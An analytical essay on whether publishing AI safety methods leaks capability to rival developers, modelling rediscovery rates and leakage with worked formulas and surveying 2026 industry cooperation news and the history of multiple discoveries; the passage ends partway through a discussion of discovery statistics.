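# Would rivals have found it anyway? Independent rediscovery and the real leakage cost of sharing AI safety methods

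## What leaks when a safety method is shared

A safety method is a technique that AI developers use to make their systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Some safety methods change how a model learns. For example, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. With other methods, developers inspect a model's inner workings, test it, or monitor it once customers are using it, without changing the model. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), publish many of these methods and can keep others private.

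Publishing a safety method lets other companies use it to protect their users. But a rival AI developer may also use it to build a more capable system. One reply is that the rival would soon have found the method anyway, so publication only speeds this up. The strength of that reply depends on how often, and how quickly, developers independently make the same discoveries.

### Why a safety method can make a model more capable

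Work on safety can also make a system more powerful. A model that does what people ask is a better product, and a method that gets it to follow instructions can bring out abilities that it had shown only unreliably. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it also made models more helpful, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research.

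They also counted the papers on safe development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, of which 31 were about better ways of using human feedback and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's beliefs and reasoning from its internal numbers. Ten were about robustness to unusual inputs, nine were about tests for dangerous capabilities, and none were about controlling a model that its developer does not trust. So the largest group is in the area where safety and usefulness overlap most. This fits the idea that companies study what also improves their products, but doesn't prove it. The count leaves out whatever the companies chose not to publish, which may well include the methods that rivals would most like to have.

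*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for a more detailed classification of safety work by what a competitor could gain from it. The rivals in question are states, chiefly the United States and China, but most of the technical reasoning also applies to companies. The paper covers four areas.

Verification mechanisms are ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Checking a claim that someone has already made doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model, so the risk is low. But inspectors in a data centre might learn a good deal about the hardware, and mathematical checking of a model could reveal properties that its developers had not known about.

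Sharing protocols, such as the safety frameworks in which developers describe how they will assess and manage risk, leaks even less, because they mostly record what all the parties already know.

Shared infrastructure is a harder case, because a software package that speeds up safety experiments may speed up ordinary development too. But Bucknall and colleagues add that so much infrastructure for AI research already exists that one more tool may contribute very little, a version of the argument that rivals would have had it anyway.

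Sharing evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, can reveal ways to improve models, even though measuring a model does not itself improve it. To find the worst a model could do, an evaluator must draw out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques in products. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" markedly improved its results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the phrase in their standing instructions. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also give a developer who wants that ability a target.

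Interpretability lies outside these four areas. Delaney and colleagues call it "relatively unproblematic to publish". They also think some robustness work is safer unpublished, because attackers could learn from it how to get round a model's defences. Publishing such work carries a real risk, but does not make rivals more capable.

The risk of leakage is highest for methods that change how a model responds to requests or draw out its existing abilities, and lowest for methods that check a claim or codify common knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues describe an example of low leakage from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. Whether a given AI method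 can be separated as easily from sensitive information is a matter of judgement, and neither paper measured how much capability any particular method gave to anyone.

### Gross and marginal leakage

Gross leakage is all the capability that rivals gain from using a shared safety method. Marginal leakage is the part of that gain they would not have had as early if the developer had not shared the method.

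Suppose a developer publishes a method today, and a rival gets it working in two months and uses it until it goes out of date in month 26. The gross leakage is the rival's whole gain over those 24 months. Without publication, the rival would have been using the method by month 8 anyway, so publication adds only six months of use. If the method is worth the same to the rival every month, the marginal leakage is a quarter of the gross.

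If the rival would never have obtained the method otherwise, the two figures are equal. If it would have had a working version by month 2 without help, the marginal leakage is zero, even if its engineers copied the whole method from the paper.

Counting months of early use is a fair start, but it can understate the harm when gains build on one another. In the example, the six months of early use stop mattering in month 8. But a rival that uses those months to build a better model, and then uses that model to help build the next, may still be ahead of where it would otherwise have been long after that.

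A rival can come to have a method in three ways:

1. It finds the method by its own work, without the first developer's publication or secrets. This is rediscovery. The rediscovery rate is the chance per month that a rival which lacks the method finds it independently.
2. It rebuilds the method from a publication. The rebuilding time is the time the rival needs, from publication, to get the method working. In the example it is two months.
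3. It learns of an unpublished method through staff moves, products, rumour or theft. The leak rate is the chance per month that this happens.

Keeping a method secret only stops rivals from rebuilding it from the published work. They can still rediscover it or get it through a leak, and month 8 in the example is when the first of these happens. So publishing can add little leakage even for a method that no rival would ever have invented, if the developer is bad at keeping secrets. For the same reason, a rival having the same method a year later is weak evidence of rediscovery until someone has ruled out a leak.

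Month 8 also cannot be observed, because rivals have no reason to keep looking for a method once it is public. Rediscovery times therefore have to be estimated from other evidence. One source is the history of discovery, which contains both multiples (discoveries that two or more parties made independently) and singletons (discoveries that only one party made). Another is methods that their owners withheld. Some of these will not have been rediscovered yet, so we know only that their rediscovery time is longer than the time observed. Leaving out these censored cases would make rediscovery look faster than it is, because only the quick ones would remain in the sample.

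### A faster field and a lost lead

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two harms covered by the term "leakage." The first is that the whole field moves faster, so dangerous capabilities arrive sooner everywhere. The second is that the publisher loses its lead over a particular rival.

The case against a faster field is that safety work needs time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On that view, a safety method that also speeds up everyone's capability gains leaves less time for safety work, whoever is in front.

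The two harms, a smaller lead for the publisher and a more capable frontier, can easily occur separately. If a publisher is ahead of everyone and already uses its own method, rivals that adopt the method narrow its lead, but the most capable system in the world does not immediately improve. The frontier advances only indirectly, if the publisher speeds up because its rivals are closer or if a rival combines the method with its own strengths. If a small laboratory far behind the leaders publishes a good idea and the leading company adopts it, the frontier advances at once, although the small laboratory had no lead to lose.

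To measure a lost lead, we need to estimate when the particular rival would have had the method, whereas to measure a faster field, we need to estimate when the developers at the front would have had it. Those developers probably search harder and have more people searching. A single estimate of month 8 for "rivals" in general ignores this difference.

Safety methods can also do harm by speeding up the field, and secrecy may not prevent this. Bucknall and colleagues note that if a line of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities, that can be a reason not to do it at all, even alone. A frontier developer that withholds such a method but uses it in its own models protects its lead and still advances the frontier. Delaney and colleagues list commercial disadvantage and national security among the reasons a company might not publish safety work, and it can be hard for outsiders to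 tell which of these, if either, is the company's reason.

Bucknall and colleagues also warn that working with a rival could expose sensitive information about other technologies or allow sabotage, such as a backdoor in a jointly built tool. Neither risk counts as leakage here, because neither involves a gain in AI capability from the method itself.

### Sharing between developers in late 2026

Developers have begun to talk about cooperating in ways that go beyond publishing papers. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). His reported remarks leave open whether the three companies exchange methods, test results or only plans. Anthropic and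 Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

A more definite proposal, for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models, seems to have come to nothing. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* revealed the talks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that under a legally binding agreement each company would reportedly get access to the other's commercial models to look for weaknesses, and would keep none of the data. Rai wrote as if the negotiations were still going on, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's account better. The deal would have leaked little about safety methods in any case,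 because each company would have tested a product the other already sells without seeing how the other made it safe.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could include agreements to share safety methods. Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no need to wait for one, and Lehane said the same. Some AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

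Current and former antitrust officials were cool toward an exemption for safety collaboration, according to a commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

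Mondaq distinguishes between technical information and commercial decisions, and this is the distinction that matters for safety methods. In a 2014 policy statement, the two agencies said that sharing technical cyber-threat information, including defensive measures, is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are much more likely to raise them. A safety method looks more like a defensive measure, though it could be harder to classify if its description revealed how a company trains its next model. The class action that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscribers filed on 18 September challenges the alleged agreement to slow down, which is different from sharing techniques. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown, and most opposed an exemption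 but saw value in guidance from the agencies.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower remedy, a carve-out that would let AI companies share information on loss of control over AI systems, on cyber and biological threats, and on attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. According to an unnamed source cited by Claims Journal, the text had gone into the annual defence bill. There was still no new law by early December, according to an Axios story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same story lists Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which include independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. None of those would require developers to share their safety methods with each other.

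OpenAI has granted its deepest access to outsiders who do not compete with it. In November it signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that they may see source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the evaluation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish them, so rivals can read them.

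## Calculating the leakage that publication adds

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made an early version of the rediscovery argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people who defend against misuse. One factor they weigh is "counterfactual possession", the possibility that a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even without the publication, by discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when a different group publishes. The likelier this is, the less the publication matters.

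The attackers in their examples are criminals and states that run disinformation campaigns, not AI companies. But an appendix extends the framework to people who cause harm unintentionally, by using a technology negligently or putting other goals ahead of its risks. This would include a rival that builds a more capable system without enough care.

Researchers were already using the argument when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that generates text, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a research paper, while very few outside the AI research community could have had the paper's insight themselves.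 The students showed that the rebuilding time was short, but not that the rediscovery rate was high, because OpenAI had already published part of the work. A short rebuilding time increases the leakage from publishing a method, since rivals start using it sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the argument on timing in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that openness would leave the leading developer with rivals too close behind for it to stop and make its system safe. If the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is finished, for example, a developer whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose its lead by doing that work. But if advanced AI is still far off, Bostrom thought, information released now may well have spread to everyone anyway by the final stage of the race, so openness would do less harm early than late. He thought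 openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness, and leakage is one form of that spill-over.

### The basic formula

The calculation needs three quantities:

- k is the rate, per month, at which a rival would come by the method without publication. It is the rediscovery rate plus the leak rate.
- r is the rebuilding time in months.
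- c is the value of the capability that a rival gains from each month of using the method.

If k is constant and the developer keeps the method secret, the chance that the rival still lacks it after t months is e^(−kt), and the rival's average wait is 1/k months. For example, if the rediscovery rate and the leak rate are each 1/24 per month, k is 1/12 and the average wait is 12 months. In each month that the rival still lacks the method, it has about an 8% chance of getting it.

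If the developer publishes, the rival has the method working by month r at the latest. Publication therefore makes a difference only after month r, and only for as long as the rival would still have lacked the method. Adding up e^(−kt) over all the time after month r gives the expected months of added use, e^(−kr) / k. So:

marginal leakage = c × e^(−kr) / k

Here e^(−kr) is the chance that the rival would not already have the method by the time it could have rebuilt it from the paper. In that case, without the paper, it would have had to wait another 1/k on average.

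If rebuilding a published method takes three months and a rival would take 12 months on average to find it independently, publication adds 9.3 months of use. If the average wait is four months, publication adds 1.9 months. Cutting the wait to a third cuts the leakage to about a fifth, because a quick rival will often find the method on its own before it could finish rebuilding it from the publication.

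Publishing adds more leakage when the developer has better security. In the example where k is 1/12, half of k comes from leaks. If the developer halves its leak rate, the average wait rises to 16 months and the leakage from publishing rises from 9.3 months to 13.3.

Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that a rival has the method working as soon as it rediscovers it. If the rival needs the same three months to turn its own idea into a working method, the delay applies with or without publication and cancels out. Publication then adds the full 12 months rather than 9.3.

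A constant k is also a simplification. Bostrom makes the same assumption in a small model where each researcher has key ideas at a steady rate, and he calls the model too simple to be realistic. In that model, a rival with ten times as many researchers on the problem rediscovers a method at ten times the rate. But the rediscovery rate is not constant for a method that depends on several ideas, because a rival rarely has all of them early on. Suppose a method needs three ideas, each with an average wait of four months. The average wait for all three is 7.3 months, and publication adds 4.5 months of use. The formula with a 7.3-month wait gives 4.9 months, which is close, but it overstates the chance of very early rediscovery. The chance that the rival has all three ideas within a month is about 1%, while a constant rate implies 13%.

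The last simplification, that every month is worth the same, may be the most serious. Early gains can build on one another, as the first section noted. The assumption also fails in Bostrom's example of the six months of safety work. If a developer is eight months ahead and needs six of them to make its system safe, it can lose two months of its lead and still finish the work in time. If it loses a third month, it can't finish without falling behind.

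### Limiting the months that count

The formula counts added use for as long as the rival would have lacked the method, but methods go out of date. Let H be the month after which the gain no longer matters, perhaps because something better has replaced the method. Then:

marginal leakage = c × (e^(−kr) − e^(−kH)) / k

With a 12-month wait and a three-month rebuilding time, setting H = 6 reduces the use that publication adds from 9.3 months to 2.1. The most it could add is three months, because the rival cannot start before month 3 and the gain stops mattering at month 6.

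The table gives the added months of use for other waits, always with a rebuilding time of three months.

| Average wait without publication | No limit | H = 24 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 months | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 9.3 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| 30 months | 27.1 | 13.7 | 2.6 |
| Rival never gets it | Unlimited | 21 | 3 |

The bottom row is the gross leakage. If a method will be obsolete in six months, it makes little difference whether rivals would have needed one year or ten to find it, so the developer can use the gross figure of three months as a cautious estimate. If the method will be useful for two years, the gross figure is nearly three times the marginal figure for a 12-month wait, so it is worth estimating k carefully.

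Bostrom's point about timing leads to a different limit, because he was concerned with the final stage of the race, which may start long after publication. Suppose only months 36 to 48 matter. A rival with a 12-month average wait would probably have the method by then anyway, so publication adds only 0.4 months of use during that period. With a 30-month average wait, it adds 3.0 months. This strongly supports openness about methods that are many years from the critical period, provided that the rival's early use of them doesn't leave it permanently further ahead. The argument is weak for anyone who thinks the critical period is close.

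The limit also helps to explain which rivals gain most. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors that are able to apply published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Take three rivals and a method that matters for 24 months:

- A leading laboratory would wait two months on average and could rebuild the method in one. Publication adds 1.2 months of use.
- A capable but smaller company would wait 18 months and could rebuild in four. Publication adds 9.7 months.
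- A weak developer would need 30 months to rebuild. Publication adds nothing that matters.

A developer that considers only its strongest rival will therefore underestimate how much publication helps the others. Shevlane and Dafoe criticize the debate over text generation on similar grounds, since states' ability to do their own research does not remove the risk from the many less capable wrongdoers. But someone who worries mainly about the speed of the whole field has reason to give the leading laboratory's 1.2 months more weight than the smaller company's 9.7.

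### What uncertainty about the rate does

Nobody can know k for a method that no rival has found yet. A developer might reasonably think a rival is equally likely to find its method in about two months or in about 30. The average of those two waits is 16 months. One shortcut is to average the two rates, 1/2 and 1/30 per month, and use the result in the formula, but that average rate implies a wait of only 3.75 months.

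With a three-month rebuilding time, the shortcut gives only 1.7 months of added use. The correct method, averaging the leakage calculated for each possibility, gives 13.8 months, about eight times as much. The case in which the rival would have taken 30 months contributes 98% of that. Methods that nobody else would find for years therefore account for most of the expected leakage from publishing, even when they are in the minority.

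This is less extreme if we limit the months that count. With H = 6, the correct figure is 1.5 months and the shortcut gives 0.9 months.

So even if most methods of a certain kind are quickly rediscovered, that doesn't justify publishing a particular one. The developer has to ask how likely this method is to be an exception, and how much it would matter if it were. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post by two researchers who had consulted many others, makes the related point that a few findings have far larger effects than the rest, so a small number of publishing decisions account for most of the impact. Publishing five minor results without harm therefore doesn't show that a major one will be harmless.

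Average leakage depends heavily on whether the most valuable methods are also the ones rivals would take longest to find. Suppose half of all methods are worth 1 unit a month to a rival and half are worth 4, and that half would take a rival two months to find and half would take 30. Leaving out rebuilding time, the average leakage is 40 units if value and wait are unrelated, 61 if the valuable methods are the ones that take 30 months, and 19 if they are the ones that take two. Valuable methods could plausibly have either shorter or longer waits. Many people search for a valuable method, which shortens the wait, but a method may also be valuable because it depends on an unusual insight, which lengthens it. Evidence on how often discoveries are repeated can help decide between these possibilities only if it separates important discoveries from minor ones.

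Uncertainty also gives a developer a reason to wait, because publication is harder to reverse than secrecy. Bostrom notes that starting out open has an opportunity cost if it is easier to go from closed to open than the other way. In the example with even odds, there is a 57% chance that the rival finds the method within six months. If it does, publishing adds no leakage to that rival. If it does not, the probability that this is one of the slow cases rises from 50% to 94%, and the expected leakage from publishing rises from 13.8 months to 25.6. However, the developer may not be able to tell whether the rival has found the method, since rivals keep secrets too.

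*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee with at least one outside expert sign off on every decision to restrict a result. Before signing off, the committee would consider who could misuse the result, how plausible and how large the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure to allow, and when to reconsider. None of these five considerations directly covers how soon others would find the result. The committee would have to include that in its estimate of harm, and the date for reconsidering is an obvious time to revise that estimate.

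The same proposal would have researchers publish the existence of a restriction and the basic reason for it, so that others can contest the decision. This may add some leakage, because knowing that a method exists can make it easier to find. If an announcement doubled k from 1/12 to 1/6, a rival's average wait would fall from 12 months to six. That six-month reduction is about two-thirds of the 9.3 months of leakage that full publication would add. A vague announcement would presumably have a much smaller effect.

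Showing the method to a few trusted people, as *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends for work with a high potential to advance capabilities, also raises k by increasing the leak rate. If it adds 1/24 to a k of 1/12, the rival's average wait falls from 12 months to eight. That four-month reduction is less than half of what publication would cause, and the safety researchers who were shown the method can still use it.

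### The safety benefit shrinks too

One objection is that if rivals would soon have found the method anyway, they would also soon have had its safety benefits, so sharing it does less good as well as less harm.

Let s be the safety value of one month of a rival's use of the method. If the rival gets both uses at the same time, the net value of sharing is (s − c) × e^(−kr) / k. Faster rediscovery, meaning a higher k, makes this value smaller and the decision to publish less important, but it cannot by itself change whether the value is positive or negative. When s is smaller than c, sharing does net harm whether the rival would have taken a month or a decade to find the method.

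The objection is correct given its assumptions, but it leaves out benefits that don't depend on how soon rivals would have found the method themselves. Researchers who publish get feedback and a reason to check their findings more carefully. Their employers also find it easier to recruit, because researchers like to publish. Suppose these benefits are worth 5 units. The developer should withhold the method if the net harm from rivals' use is 9, but publish it if quicker rediscovery cuts that harm to 2.

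The objection also assumes that the safety and capability uses arrive together, which is often doubtful. A company may find a technique while trying to make its product more useful and never apply it to safety. Or those who would use the method for safety, such as university researchers and small developers, may find it much later than the company that would exploit its capability use. In such cases, each use has its own rediscovery time.

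Suppose rivals would find the capability use on their own in three months and the safety use in 15. Each month of earlier capability use does 4 units of harm, and each month of earlier safety use brings 1 unit of benefit. Ignoring rebuilding time, sharing brings the capability use forward by three months, for a harm of 12, and the safety use forward by 15 months, for a benefit of 15. The net value is +3, even though a month of capability use counts four times as much. If rivals would have found both uses in three months, the net value would be −9. Adding a three-month rebuilding time for both uses, and treating the waits as averages, raises +3 to about +7.9, because rivals would often have found the capability use before they could have rebuilt it.

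Sharing is worthwhile if the safety value times the wait for the safety use exceeds the capability value times the wait for the capability use. In the example, the safety wait has to be longer than 12 months. At ten months, the net benefit would be −2. So a developer that relies on a difference between the two waits needs a reason to think the difference is large enough, and a fairly good estimate of it.

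Without publication, a method's safety use could instead be found first. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defenders against AI misuse on a platform such as Facebook are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. They think such companies would be the most likely to discover the relevant insight independently, in which case publication mostly helps the attackers. Similarly, a leading AI laboratory with a strong safety team might find a method's safety use long before less careful rivals found either use. Bostrom also expected safety work to be relatively open in any case. If he is right, somebody else would soon publish the safety use.

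For some methods there may be only one clock, because a rival would discover the safety and capabilities uses together. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* suggests that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more likely it is to help capabilities, because both depend on understanding the model. The argument from two clocks therefore fits methods with a separate, commercially obvious use better than it fits general insights into how models work.

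### Stopping publication altogether

Some people in the AI safety community would go much further than delaying the occasional paper. In the LessWrong post *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argued that almost any idea about AI might help people build dangerous systems, and that researchers should share their work only in private with others they trust. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so a published idea will mostly reach people working on capabilities.

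Leake anticipated the reply that an idea is already out there, arguing that ideas can be more or less public and that drawing more attention to a half-known idea can still speed up its use. In the formula, this means the rival's wait is short but not zero. Leake also argued that an idea's probably small effect is no excuse for publishing it if that effect is in the wrong direction.

The most useful reply on the forum compared the sizes of the two fields. Suppose that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety and that both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capability research would speed up by at most about 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, and safety research went half as fast because they could no longer build on one another's results, secrecy would slow safety research far more than capability research.

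Both sides appeal to the size of the capability field. For Leake, a large field means many people who can use a published idea. In the reply, it means many people already producing their own ideas, so one more from a safety researcher adds little. I think the reply is right about the average idea, because how many people read an idea matters less than how much it improves on what they already had. The reply is much weaker for the rare idea that capability researchers would not have had for years. Leake's supporters cited reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety method that contributed disproportionately to capabilities, though others disputed this.

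Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop that method, made a rough calculation, quoted in *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*. He assumed safety researchers were 1% or 10% of all AI researchers, depending on the definition. He guessed that safety researchers who ignored the side effects of their work would speed up capabilities about 10% as much as if they worked on capabilities directly. He also guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good.

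With the larger share of researchers, safety work speeds up capabilities by 1% (10% of 10%). If we weight capabilities progress ten times as heavily as safety progress, that does as much harm as losing 10% of safety progress. If secrecy prevented all of this harm but halved the speed of safety research, it would do five times as much harm as good. For secrecy to break even, safety research would have to speed up capabilities half as much as direct capability work does, instead of a tenth as much. These figures come from multiplying guesses, and the guess that secrecy halves the speed of safety research comes from a different person than the others. But they show how far off the estimates would have to be for secrecy to break even.

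*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* tried to adapt Christiano's model to a single publication, but acknowledged that hard numbers are essentially impossible to get. Its author later added a note saying that he no longer endorsed the post as strongly and had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous a given piece of research was, crediting a criticism by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda thinks, as he also wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, that newcomers worry about this far too much and that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish. He thinks research that would directly cause harm if published is mostly not worth doing.

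The size of the fields is a good argument against a general rule of not publishing, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish an exceptional method. A developer could accept the forum's calculation and still withhold one paper in a hundred.

### When the rate depends on what others publish

So far k has covered only a rival's own discoveries and leaks from the first developer. A rival can also read about the method when a third developer finds and publishes it, and this can matter more than the rival's own efforts.

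Suppose a developer has five rivals. Each finds the method independently at a rate of 1/24 per month and publishes half of what it finds. Any one rival then learns the method at a rate of 1/24 from its own work plus 1/48 from each of the other four, or 1/8 in total, so its average wait is eight months. The wait would be 24 months if no rival ever published and 4.8 months if they always did.

With a three-month rebuilding time, the formula gives an added use of 21.2 months if nobody else publishes, 5.5 if the others publish half the time, and 2.6 if they always do. The middle figure should be about 7.1, because a rival that learns of the method from another's paper also has to rebuild it. The method and the researchers are the same in all three cases, so an estimate of k from a period when everyone published would be much too high for a period when the leading developers keep their methods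 to themselves.

It is also easy to confuse the time until somebody finds a method with the time until a particular rival has it. In the example, the first of the five rivals finds the method after 4.8 months on average. If none of them publishes, each of the others still has to wait 24 months on average. Another forum post, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, claims that a gap of this kind, between a discovery in a small community and wide public knowledge, "drastically" slowed progress. A commenter asked what the evidence was for "drastically". The post also calls it dangerous to argue that pushing capabilities forward does little harm if others will soon do similar work.

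The argument can be dangerously self-fulfilling. Suppose all six developers start out secretive. Each would calculate that publishing adds 21.2 months of use for each rival, and might well decide against it. If each instead expects the others to publish everything, it calculates that publishing adds only 2.6 months, decides that this does little harm, and publishes. Everyone's expectation proves correct, and every calculation was accurate given what the others were doing. Yet the methods reach all the rivals far sooner than if all six had held back, and none of the six counted that difference as a harm caused by its own decision.

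The same reasoning can lead developers to keep a useful method private. If every developer expects someone else to publish the safety use, each may decide that its own paper would add too little to justify the work or the loss of a commercial advantage, in which case nobody publishes.

Shevlane and Dafoe would leave other people's publications out of the decision for this reason. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" rather than consider the effect of their own paper. They would also exclude the similar argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature.

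This seems right for a company choosing a publication policy, since its rivals will notice the policy and may copy it. It is less convincing for a single decision when the others' behaviour is already settled. If a rival has submitted the same method to a conference next month, holding back a paper will protect almost nothing, whatever the ideal policy would be. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) notes that even if one institute withholds a result, others may make the same discovery and publish it, and that those who publish while others withhold may gain a competitive edge. The paper therefore recommends preparing society for the technology as well as restricting knowledge of it and avoiding some research altogether.

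A developer could do the calculation twice, once with its best estimate of what others will publish and once assuming they will publish nothing. In the example, the leakage is 5.5 months (or 7.1) in the first case and 21.2 months in the second. If the safety benefit outweighs the leakage in both cases, the developer can publish whatever its rivals plan to do. If it does so only in the first case, the case for publishing depends on others publishing too, and the developer would do better to ask them about their plans first, if the law allows it.

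## How often discoveries are made more than once

A developer that wants to estimate k can start with history. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at almost the same time. These cases show that independent rediscovery happens, but the leakage calculation also depends on how often it happens and how long it takes.

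### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton compiled 264 such cases for a 1961 paper and called them multiples in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434 in a decade of searching by hand. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) describes his list as the largest to date.

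Merton concluded from his cases that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* dates this statement to 1961. He argued that scientists worry a great deal about being first, which suggests that others are usually close behind. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible of Merton's arguments. On this view, a singleton is a discovery that others would also have made if someone had not published it first.

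This hypothesis is hard to falsify. If a second discoverer turns up, the discovery counts as a multiple, and if nobody does, a defender can say that the first publication put others off. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

Even if Merton was right, his claim is only that the rediscovery rate, k, is above zero for every discovery. Rediscovery is eventually inevitable at any such rate, but the average wait is one year if k is 1/12 per month and a century if k is 1/1,200 per month. Merton's multiples also include discoveries that somebody made again years later without knowing of the original, and these count the same as discoveries by contemporaries such as Darwin and Wallace. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) gives the example of two theorems about surfaces and volumes that Pappus found around 300 AD and Paul Guldin found again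 in the early seventeenth century.

In 1963 Merton was more careful, saying that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians know which scientists solved a problem, but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many people, of what ability, have to work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of people on a problem to avoid duplication, the discovery might not come in the period that mattered. For the same reason, how often a rival rediscovers a method depends on whether it has anyone working on the problem.

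The most basic objection to the lists, raised by critics described in *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), is that they leave out singletons, the discoveries made only once. Simonton's 1,434 multiples would be 14% of 10,000 discoveries but only 0.14% of a million. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* makes the same point about Ogburn and Thomas, who showed that several people can have the same idea but did not survey all ideas. Treating a list of multiples as a sample of all discoveries therefore overestimates the rediscovery rate. The lists also miss multiples that no historian noticed, which biases the estimate downward, but probably by much less.

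### Inferring the discoveries that are missing

If discoveries arrive at random, we can estimate what the lists leave out. Suppose that many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, and that all discoveries are equally hard. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, so a discovery with μ finders on average has exactly n with probability μⁿe^(−μ) / n!.

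This makes the ratio of triplets (discoveries with three finders) to doublets (discoveries with two) equal to μ/3. So if a list has one triplet for every three doublets, μ is 1. The formula then implies that 37% of possible discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have more than one. A list of only multiples would be enough to estimate how many possible discoveries had one finder and how many had none.

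Li and colleagues tested the Poisson model on four datasets: Merton's 264 multiples, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified themselves from citations. The model fits none of them, because discoveries with many finders are much more common in all four than it predicts.

One possible reason is that discoveries are not equally hard. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are hard, with 0.1 finders on average, and half are easy, with 1.9. The overall average is still one finder, but the distribution changes:

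| Number of finders | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Half hard, half easy | 52.7% | 18.7% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 2.2% |

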